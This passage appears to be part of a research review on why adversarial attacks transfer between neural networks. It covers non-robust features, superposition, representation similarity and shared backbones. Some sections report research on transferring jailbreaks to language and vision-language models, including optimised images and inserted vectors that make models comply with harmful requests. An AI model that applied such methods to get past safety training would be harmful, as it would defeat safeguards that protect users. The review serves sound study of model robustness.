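Ilyas and colleagues study two classes of data with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker penalized for larger changes can do the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others.

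### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main evidence comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary network on the 50,000 training images.
2. Give each image a new label, either at random or by moving to the next class in a fixed order, so that every dog becomes a "frog".
3. Alter each image slightly so that the network gives it the new label. The change has a length of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.
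4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set simply looks mislabelled. The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes of animal. These are the new networks' accuracies on ordinary test images (in per cent):

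| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The figures for shifted labels are lower but more informative. In that training set, every image labelled "frog" shows a dog faintly altered towards "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would label ordinary dogs as frogs and get almost every test image wrong. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 43.7% of test images correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. It must have learned mostly from the faint alterations, and what it learned applied to new, unaltered photographs.

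For comparison, the researchers made the altered images by attacking an adversarially trained network, which should rely little on fragile patterns. They then trained a new network on those images with shifted labels. It classified 5.8% of test images correctly and gave the shifted label to 65.5%. It had no useful faint pattern to learn from, so it learned the visible content.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also describes an attempt to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The new image keeps the features that this network uses, but its other features no longer predict the label. A network trained normally on these images classified 85.4% of normal test images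 correctly, and 21.9% under an attack of length 0.5. Under the same attack, a network trained normally on the original images got 0%, and an adversarially trained one got 70.9%. Changing the training data therefore improved robustness, but in this experiment accuracy under attack was still less than a third of what adversarial training achieved.

### From shared features to transfer

If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, architectures that readily learn one network's non-robust features should also be easy to fool with attacks built on that network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each one on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and recorded its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often adversarial examples built on the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of each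 architecture. The architectures that reached higher accuracy after training on the altered images were also fooled more often, and the same was true of targeted attacks.

The comparison covers only five architectures, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could produce both results. Still, the relation fits the theory, and one of the theory's critics soon provided a more demanding test.

### Leaks, distillation and bugs

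In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Three of the comments are directly relevant to transfer.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the altered images contain traces of robust features. An attack that pushes an image towards "frog" may make it look slightly more like a frog, and when labels are random, the original image's features don't consistently work against that trace. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-label set, so robust features probably account for part of the full network's 63.3%. It reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the shifted-label set. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they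 had designed the shifted-label set to rule out this kind of leak.

Another concern is that the new network merely copies the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy. He kept only the 18,768 training images that the network got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images still classified 49.7% of test images correctly. Wallace concluded that a trained model's wrong labels carry information about that model, so learning from them is a form of distillation (training one model to imitate another) and does not require adversarial changes to the images.

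Engstrom and colleagues accept the description. They argue that the new network acquires the old network's features and could not do well on new photographs unless those features were useful. This seems right, although Wallace's result shows that good accuracy after training on wrong labels is not by itself evidence of non-robust features. The shifted-label experiment avoids this problem because the visible content of its images points to the wrong answer.

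The most important comment for transfer is by Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples designed not to transfer. The attack had to fool one network while ten others of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. Nakkiran then tried the images on a freshly trained network, and also repeated the shifted-label experiment with them (all figures in per cent):

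| Attack | Fools its own network | Gives the same wrong label on a new network | After training on the images: correct labels | After training on the images: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit on each pixel | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Non-transferring, limit on each pixel | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Standard, limit on total length | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Non-transferring, limit on total length | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

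The new network also learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs from the images that did not transfer. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single model, and Nakkiran calls these bugs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. Their point is a good one, because across the four rows the new network also learned more from the attacks that transfer better. However, the result for the standard attack with a limit on each pixel qualifies the original finding, because the new network learned more from the visible content (40.4%) than from the faint changes (23.7%). How much a network learns from non-robust features evidently depends on the attack used to isolate them.

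Nakkiran also showed that overfitting to wrong labels can produce adversarial examples even when the data contains no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A neural network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the noisy labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel made it fail on almost every test image.

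The formal definition is the weakest part of the account. Nakkiran points out that for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data, by letting the function vary wildly right next to the natural images. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the definition, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset from the fact that it has them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions allow features they did not have in mind, and they rely on the experiments to exclude them, since a contrived feature would not have helped a network classify new photographs.

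### When models make different mistakes

If two networks use the same non-robust features, an adversarial image should lead both to the same wrong label. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens on three datasets with ten classes each. When an attack transferred, both models usually gave the same wrong label. Across pairs of models, the rate of these shared mistakes correlated almost perfectly with the overall transfer rate (above 0.99). Both rates were higher when the models' decision boundaries were closer together.

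Even near-identical models sometimes made different mistakes. In one case, two networks had the same architecture and starting weights and differed only in chance events during training, such as the order of the images. A one-step targeted attack built on one still led the other to a different wrong label about 20% of the time. Larger changes to the image led models to make the same mistake more often, but did not reduce the share of different mistakes.

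Waseda and colleagues explain this by proposing that an attack usually alters several non-robust features at once. An altered image of a cat may contain some "dog" features and some "frog" features. Two networks that have learned both sets will still disagree about the image if one gives more weight to the dog features and the other to the frog features. As evidence, the researchers report that images that cause different mistakes can contain non-robust features of both wrong classes.

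This is plausible, and it would help explain why Liu, Chen and colleagues saw much less agreement with 1,000 labels than Waseda and colleagues saw with ten. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because shared features can now lead to the same mistake or to different ones, and predicting which requires knowing how strongly each network relies on each feature.

### Features that depend on the training method

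All of these networks learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn in other ways. They considered three methods that need no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
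- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from an image.

The researchers used each method to train networks on images that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 with supervised learning (training on labels) but at most 0.14 with contrastive learning and diffusion.

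Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, and "not real features". The second claim may be too strong, because contrastive learning on CIFAR-10 kept 0.43 of its normal accuracy when it learned from these features. If its normal accuracy were 80%, it would still get about 34% of test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. Other training methods also have their own non-robust features. When the researchers extracted them from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network trained on them reached 60% accuracy. A supervised network reached 19%, and the other two methods did little better than guessing.

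Attacks transferred easily between three architectures trained with supervised learning, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Ilyas and colleagues had predicted transfer between models trained on the same data, but it now seems that the models also have to learn from the data in a similar way.

Attacks transfer poorly between training methods partly because of what the attacker chooses to disrupt, and not only because of what the networks have learned. Li and colleagues attacked the objective of contrastive learning and measured the effect on classification accuracy, which was 78.5% without an attack. Attacking the full contrastive objective lowered accuracy only to 70.3%. Attacking a version without two components that only contrastive training uses lowered it to 59.8%, and pushing the image's representation away from its original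 value lowered it to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

Li and colleagues also retested the images from which Ilyas and colleagues had removed non-robust features. Under a stronger attack with perturbations of length 0.5, a supervised network trained on such images kept 18.9% accuracy, close to the original figure. When the test instead limited the change to each pixel and used a different robust source network, the supervised network kept 3.5% accuracy and the worst of the four methods kept 0.2%. Filtering the data evidently does not make a network robust in general.

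### Why slightly robust surrogates work better

If attacks transferred by reversing the most fragile features, the best surrogate would be an ordinary network, which uses plenty of them. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that a slightly robust surrogate works much better. They took versions of ResNet-50 that others had adversarially trained against changes of various lengths, and built targeted attacks on each version for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the percentage of images to which each victim assigned the chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels:

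| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained against changes of length 0.1 | Surrogate trained against changes of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP (transformer, trained on images with captions) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Spread over a whole photograph, a change of length 0.1 amounts to less than a tenth of one brightness level (out of 255) per pixel value. Training the surrogate against changes this small still nearly doubled the attack's success rate on VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. The attack from the ordinary surrogate almost never worked on CLIP, which differs from the surrogate in both architecture and training objective, as would be expected from Li and colleagues' results.

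The likely reason is that an attack on an ordinary surrogate reverses whichever features are easiest to reverse, and many of these matter little to other networks. Slight adversarial training makes the surrogate stop relying on its most fragile features, so the attack has to alter sturdier ones, which more networks use. With further adversarial training, the surrogate also stops relying on features that ordinary victims still use. An attack built on it then does not change those features, which would explain why success on the convolutional victims falls again.

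Springer and colleagues tested part of this explanation with attacks that target a network's internal activations instead of its label. Attacks built on slightly robust networks transferred substantially to other networks, but those built on ordinary networks did not. The researchers infer that a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, while no single ordinary network overlaps as much with all the others. If so, the most widely shared features are moderately robust: an attacker can still reverse them, but they are robust enough for very different networks to learn.

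Untargeted attacks benefit much less from a slightly robust surrogate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), an earlier study, reports only a slight gain, perhaps because any error counts as success and many features can cause one. When Springer and colleagues attacked strongly robust networks, attacks from ordinary surrogates failed and success rose with the surrogate's robustness, much as Awad and colleagues later found. Since the best level of robustness depends on the victim, it isn't surprising that the comparison of 68 defended models found no consistent pattern.

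Direct comparisons of networks support the idea that robust features are more widely shared. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones et al., 2022) compares how different architectures represent images. On ordinary photographs they appear to do so similarly, with an average similarity score of 0.67 according to *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, a blog post about the paper. Much of that similarity is misleading, because features tend to occur together in natural photographs, so two networks can respond alike while using different ones. On synthetic images that preserve only the features one network uses, the similarity was much lower, but it rose as the networks became more robust. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training made different architectures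 more alike in which changes to an image they ignore.

Jones and colleagues also found that a robust network's representation overlaps with those of many ordinary networks, but less so in the other direction. Ordinary networks may use most of the robust features and add fragile ones, which would explain why a robust surrogate is useful for attacking so many other models.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) retested this claim and found that robust networks have highly similar representations in some settings, but not consistently across datasets. The networks' predictions also do not converge as robustness increases. The disagreement arises in the final classification layer, and retraining that layer alone brings the predictions closer together. This is consistent with Waseda and colleagues' proposal that networks can share features but weigh them differently.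 An attack could therefore disturb the same internal features in two models but produce different outputs.

Knowing every feature that networks share would not explain how a network stores them or how they affect one another. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, can itself create adversarial vulnerability. They present this explanation as a complement to the non-robust feature account.

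## Similar internal representations

Each layer of a network turns an image into a vector of activations. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of these vectors, so an image that contains more of the feature has a vector that extends further in that direction. A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of them. Such overlaps cause little interference because any one image contains few of the possible features, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary images never contain.

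### How changing one feature disturbs another

Suppose that an input contains an amount $a_i$ of each feature $i$, and that the layer stores each feature along a direction $v_i$ of length 1. The activation vector is then $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Later layers read feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference, which vanishes if all the directions are at right angles.

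As an example, take three features in two dimensions, with $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (-0.8, -0.6)$, and a network that picks the feature with the highest reading. An attacker adds 0.40 of feature 3 to an input that had none:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in the original input | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Network's reading | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.67 |
| Amount in the altered input | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
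| Network's reading | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.27 |

The input still contains more of feature 1 than of any other feature, but the network now selects feature 2. Feature 3 overlaps negatively with both, and more strongly with feature 1 (−0.8) than with feature 2 (−0.6), so adding it lowers feature 1's reading more than feature 2's. In a layer with three dimensions, the features could all be at right angles, and the same change would not affect the first two readings.

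Adding 0.40 is a large change, but a real layer has far more than three features, and small changes to many of them add up. If 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, changing each by 0.01 moves the target's reading by 0.5. The effect also depends on how the features' directions are arranged. If the three directions in the example were 120 degrees apart, adding feature 3 would lower the other two readings equally, and the network would still pick feature 1.

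### Why similar data would produce similar interference

Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on an artificial task in which they could measure every overlap. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. A small linear network passes the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers can recompute the correct answer after an attack, so they count a mistake only when the network's answer is wrong for the altered input.

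They prove that the most efficient attack from class $j$ to class $k$ changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to $v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j)$. In the three-feature example, an attack from feature 1 to feature 2 should lower feature 1, raise feature 2 by the same amount, and raise feature 3 by a fifth as much. An ordinary gradient search found attacks close to this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

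The training data affect the arrangement because features that often occur together have more opportunities to interfere. Training tends to place them at angles where they disturb each other least. If the data contain many such regularities, few good arrangements remain, and separately trained networks end up with nearly the same one. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data, then tried attacks built on one network on another:

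| How the classes occur together in the data | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5% |
| In fixed pairs | 33% |
| In a fixed circular order, where neighbours often occur together | 98% |

The two networks can store the features along different axes. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of the other's, the angles between features are the same in both, and the best attack on the input is also the same.

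In a linear network like this one, the feature directions also determine the decision boundaries. The experiment therefore can't distinguish interference from the older explanation that attacks transfer because boundaries lie close together. Interference may instead explain why the boundaries of separately trained networks lie close together.

The researchers next trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed the network's answer from truck to car also changed the scores of unrelated classes, such as lowering "horse" and raising "ship". With ten classes and 2 dimensions in the narrow layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well (correlation 0.89), but narrowing the layer this much also cut accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Networks with different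 starting weights had similar patterns of overlap (correlations between 0.80 and 0.99), which the theory requires for interference to explain transfer.

The low figure of 0.16 suggests that overlaps in the last layer of an ordinary ten-class network explain little about attacks. They may matter more when there are many classes, since a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet must distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. Training can also create a bottleneck that isn't part of the network's design. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the network used 6 of its 384 dimensions instead of 29, by their estimate, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

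### The direction of cause in real networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, then reconstruct them. The networks store more features when each feature is rarer in the data, so changing how often features occur controls the amount of superposition. Across 30 networks, more superposition generally went with greater vulnerability. One exception was a dip in vulnerability where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which again shows that the arrangement of features matters.

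They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training made the toy networks store fewer features per dimension. In the networks they compared, the average overlap between features was about half as large after this training. In this setting, then, superposition and robustness affect each other.

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, so Gorton and Lewis could not count them and instead used sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a network's activations from a large set of candidate features while using only a few at a time. Greater superposition should make the reconstruction worse. They compared versions of ResNet18 that others had adversarially trained to different degrees, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately.

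This evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis can think of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error, but the non-robust feature account suggests that superposition could fall without having caused the vulnerability. If adversarial training makes a network stop using fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition would fall as a result of the network becoming robust.

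A second test measured how many autoencoder features an image activates. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 on average, and images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. This fits the idea that attacks work by disturbing many features at once. But images altered by a one-step attack activated only 128, so not every attack causes a large increase.

The missing experiment is to reduce superposition in a real network and see whether the network becomes harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this. Stevinson and colleagues varied the width of a layer in image classifiers, but their main results there concern which classes an attack disturbs, and narrowing a layer also reduces what the network can learn. Gorton and Lewis instead tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and even that effect may not hold in general. *Superposition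 as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduces superposition when a task is hard for the size of the network, but can increase the number of features when the task is easy.

The two accounts also differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, this depends on the feature and the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. On their account, shared data would make attacks transfer only if the networks also arrange their features in similar ways.

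### Attacks on the input and attacks inside the network

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-space attacks, which change a network's input, from representation-space attacks, which change its internal representation directly. Rotating the representation does not affect a data-space attack, but it can defeat a representation-space attack. The paper uses this difference to explain why some attacks transfer and others do not.

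Their argument starts with a network $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation and $w$ the weights that turn it into an output. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top} w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two changes cancel out:

$$(Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1} \phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The networks give the same output for every possible input, so any change to the input harms both equally. Now suppose that the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. The best attack on the first network points along $w$. If $Q$ is a rotation, the share of the effect that carries over to the second is

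$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This cosine has the same role as the cosine between input gradients in the formula for transferred damage, but here it compares directions inside the networks.

For a random rotation (or reflection) in $H$ dimensions, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its absolute value averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models, about 1.2% of the effect carries over on average, in either direction. The chance that 10% or more carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

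The argument is correct but covers an extreme case. The two networks compute the same function by construction, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly. Real networks agree on most ordinary inputs but can disagree on altered ones. Nakkiran built input attacks that fooled one classifier and almost never transferred. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks do not differ by a random rotation.

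They tested the idea on several types of model. For image classification, they trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed, and then optimised changes to either the pixels or the activations at a chosen layer. For language models, they studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In the representation-space version of these attacks, they inserted optimised vectors before the vectors that represent the words of the request. They could try these only on models whose internal vectors had the same length, so they used three groups of matching models, eight in all. They also optimised text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others.

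| Models | Attack | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image classifiers | Change to the pixels | Success similar to or slightly below that on the surrogates |
| Ten image classifiers | Change to the activations | Little or no transfer, with occasional success at the first layer |
| Eight separately developed language models | Inserted vectors | Almost no effect |
| Sixteen vision-language models | Text | 0% to 100% success on different victims, even within a single attack |
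| Thirteen versions of one language model | Inserted vectors | Consistent transfer, often as strong as on the surrogate |

The last row shows that attacks on representations can transfer. The thirteen versions came from fine-tuning one model with 3 billion weights on three datasets and saving it at intervals. The inserted vectors had inconsistent effects even on the models they were built for, and Gupta and colleagues say this limits their conclusions about language models. The contrast between separately developed models and versions of the same model is still clear.

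Attacking the input makes transfer possible but does not guarantee it. Text attacks, which change the input, varied widely in how well they transferred, and some failed completely on some victims. They appeared to transfer better when the surrogate and victim contained the same language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

### What similarity scores measure

To see how alike the models were inside, Gupta and colleagues used two scores. The first takes each input's representation in model A, $\mathbf{a}_i$, and in model B, $\mathbf{b}_i$, and averages the cosine between them over $n$ inputs:

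$$\mathrm{AvgCosine} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{b}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{a}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b}_i \rVert}$$

The second is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It first computes a table of similarities between every pair of inputs, $K$ for model A and $L$ for model B, usually after subtracting each model's average vector. It then compares the tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LL)}}$$

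CKA is 1 when one table is a constant multiple of the other. Rotating all of one model's representations doesn't change its table, so CKA stays the same, but the average cosine can fall to almost zero. When $Q$ is a rotation, the two networks in the proof have a CKA of exactly 1, even though representation-space attacks barely transfer between them.

Measurements on real models fit this. The fine-tuned versions scored above 0.9 on average cosine and above 0.99 on CKA. Separately developed models scored below 0.05 on average cosine, but their CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99, so a high CKA did not indicate that an attack on one model's representations would work on another.

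Some of those high CKA scores may also be artefacts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA rises with the number of dimensions $d$ relative to the number of inputs $n$, even for unrelated representations. For two sets of random vectors, CKA is roughly $d/(d+n)$. Gupta and colleagues used 100 inputs, so with 4,096 dimensions, random vectors would score about 0.98. Real representations vary along fewer directions, which should reduce the inflation, but a raw score of 0.99 is still weak evidence that two models are alike.

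Two other measures are common. Mutual nearest neighbours is the average share of an input's closest neighbours that two models have in common. Model stitching trains a simple layer to connect the early part of one network to the later part of another, then tests whether the combination still works. Researchers have also fitted a linear map between two robot policies, a closely related test. Rotating a network's internal representations affects neither measure. This makes them suitable for judging whether two networks organise information alike, but it can mislead when an attack enters partway through the network.

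### Images that fooled only one vision-language model

Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial images had failed to transfer between vision-language models, even though attacks on image classifiers and text attacks on language models both transfer. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reported this failure after testing more than 40 models. Most of them have the same basic layout as OpenVLA, in which a vision encoder feeds a language model through a projector, also called a connector or adapter.

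An image optimised on one model always worked on that model but almost never on any other, even when the two shared a vision encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group. For image classifiers, by contrast, Liu, Chen and colleagues had found that optimising on several models greatly improved transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer between nearly identical models. In one test, the victims started with the same encoder, language model and projector weights as the surrogate, and differed only in having more training data. The attack raised the victims' score for harmful compliance from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the surrogate. In another test, the victims were later versions of the surrogate. After two more passes through the training data, the score under attack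 was about 40%, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack.

In a third test, the surrogate's projector and language model were trained together from the start, while the victim's projector was first trained alone. The attack did not transfer at all, even though both models started from the same weights. Training the projector alone first is much like starting the joint training with a different projector, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that how image information enters the language model mattered.

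Gupta and colleagues tested this by comparing vision-language models at several stages, using 100 ordinary photographs. No pair of models represented the images similarly just after the projector, but models with the same language model represented them almost identically by the last layer. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks transferred. The projectors therefore seem to scramble attacks that would otherwise transfer between the language models.

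The proof helps explain why an attack transferred at a stage where the models' representations differed. The effect of a change $\delta$ depends on the weights applied to it. If two language models respond to incoming vectors in the same way, the same change will have a similar effect on both, even if their projectors map ordinary images to different vectors. For the attack to transfer, the models need to match in the part of the network after the point where the attack enters.

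The explanation is less convincing as a general rule. Attacks that change an image's pixels change the input, so under the proof's definition they are data-space attacks and should be able to transfer. Gupta and colleagues classify them as representation-space attacks because the language model was built for text and receives images as additions to its activations. The analogy is reasonable, but they applied it after the failures were known. If failed attacks can be reclassified this way, the distinction is less useful for predicting which attacks will transfer than it appears.

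Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another cause. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 adjustable values, so the search has many ways to find a pattern that works on only one model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. It reports that images built on one surrogate did transfer to other models once the method discouraged patterns specific to the surrogate. Different projectors may therefore make transfer harder without preventing it.

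Whether an attack transfers also depends on the attacker's aim. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) shows that altered photographs can cause commercial models, including versions of Gemini and Claude, to describe scenes wrongly. A single image that makes a model comply with many harmful requests has to control a long response, whereas a wrong description requires only that the model misperceive the scene, which is closer to the errors that transfer between image classifiers. The failures in 2024 are therefore poor evidence that vision-language models resist transferred attacks in general.

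### Whether representations converge as models grow

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, attacks might transfer more easily between large models in future.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to develop similar representations. A representation used for many tasks must satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations are suitable. Larger networks can represent more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. All three reasons apply to general-purpose models, and Huh and colleagues accept that a model built for one narrow task may learn its own shortcut.

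As evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures and the language models the matching captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it agreed with the vision models about which items were closest to each other. But the highest agreement score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

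Gröger and colleagues follow the same procedure with 1,024 image-caption pairs and ten neighbours per item, and show that unrelated representations would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times that, but it still means that the two models share fewer than two neighbours in ten.

Gröger and colleagues then checked whether the trend was real. Larger models have more dimensions, which inflates CKA, and more layers, which gives researchers more pairs to search for the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. If $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

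$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

After the correction, CKA no longer rose systematically with model size, and its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which items are close to each other, but not in the distances between items or the overall shape of the space.

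Training may make models less alike by some measures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity between trained models could therefore come from their shared architecture. The raw scores might also be inflated in the way Gröger and colleagues describe, so the result is another reason for caution about CKA rather than strong evidence that models diverge during training.

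Two networks can give every item the same neighbours and still store the information along different directions, so matching neighbours are not enough for attacks on representations to transfer. Attacks on the input can transfer without matching directions, but only if the networks respond alike to altered images. These studies compare responses to ordinary images and text, and Jones and colleagues found that networks that look similar on ordinary photographs can use different features. So even clear convergence would not show that attacks transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues for a direct link between similar representations and transfer in language models, using Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

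Less is known about models that control robots. Huh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that robotics lacked a standard way of representing the state of the world, partly because expensive, slow hardware limits the training data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored. However, policies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network do not need to converge to have similar representations, because they start with the same internal directions and may keep many of them.

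## A common pretrained backbone

Separately trained networks may learn the same fragile features or come to represent images in similar ways. Networks built from the same pretrained model can also share a weakness simply because their developers copied it along with the weights. Most developers don't train a large image encoder themselves. They download a public one as a backbone, add a new final part for their task and fine-tune the result. An attacker can download the same encoder.

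### How fine-tuning passes a weakness on

Write a model as $f(x) = g(E(x))$, where $E$ is the encoder and $g$ is the task head, meaning everything after the encoder. A change $\delta$ to the image displaces the encoder's output by

$$d = E(x + \delta) - E(x)$$

If two developers freeze the same encoder $E$ and train different heads $g_A$ and $g_B$, their models output $g_A(E(x) + d)$ and $g_B(E(x) + d)$ for the altered image. The displacement $d$ is the same in both, and the attacker can compute it without knowing either head.

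If a developer also tunes the encoder, its output becomes $E(x) + C(x)$, where $C$ is the change that fine-tuning made. The displacement in the victim is then

$$d_v = d + [\,C(x + \delta) - C(x)\,]$$

The term in brackets is zero for a frozen encoder. It should usually be small after light tuning with methods such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices, or adapters, which are small extra layers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the term can become large enough to cancel $d$ or change its direction.

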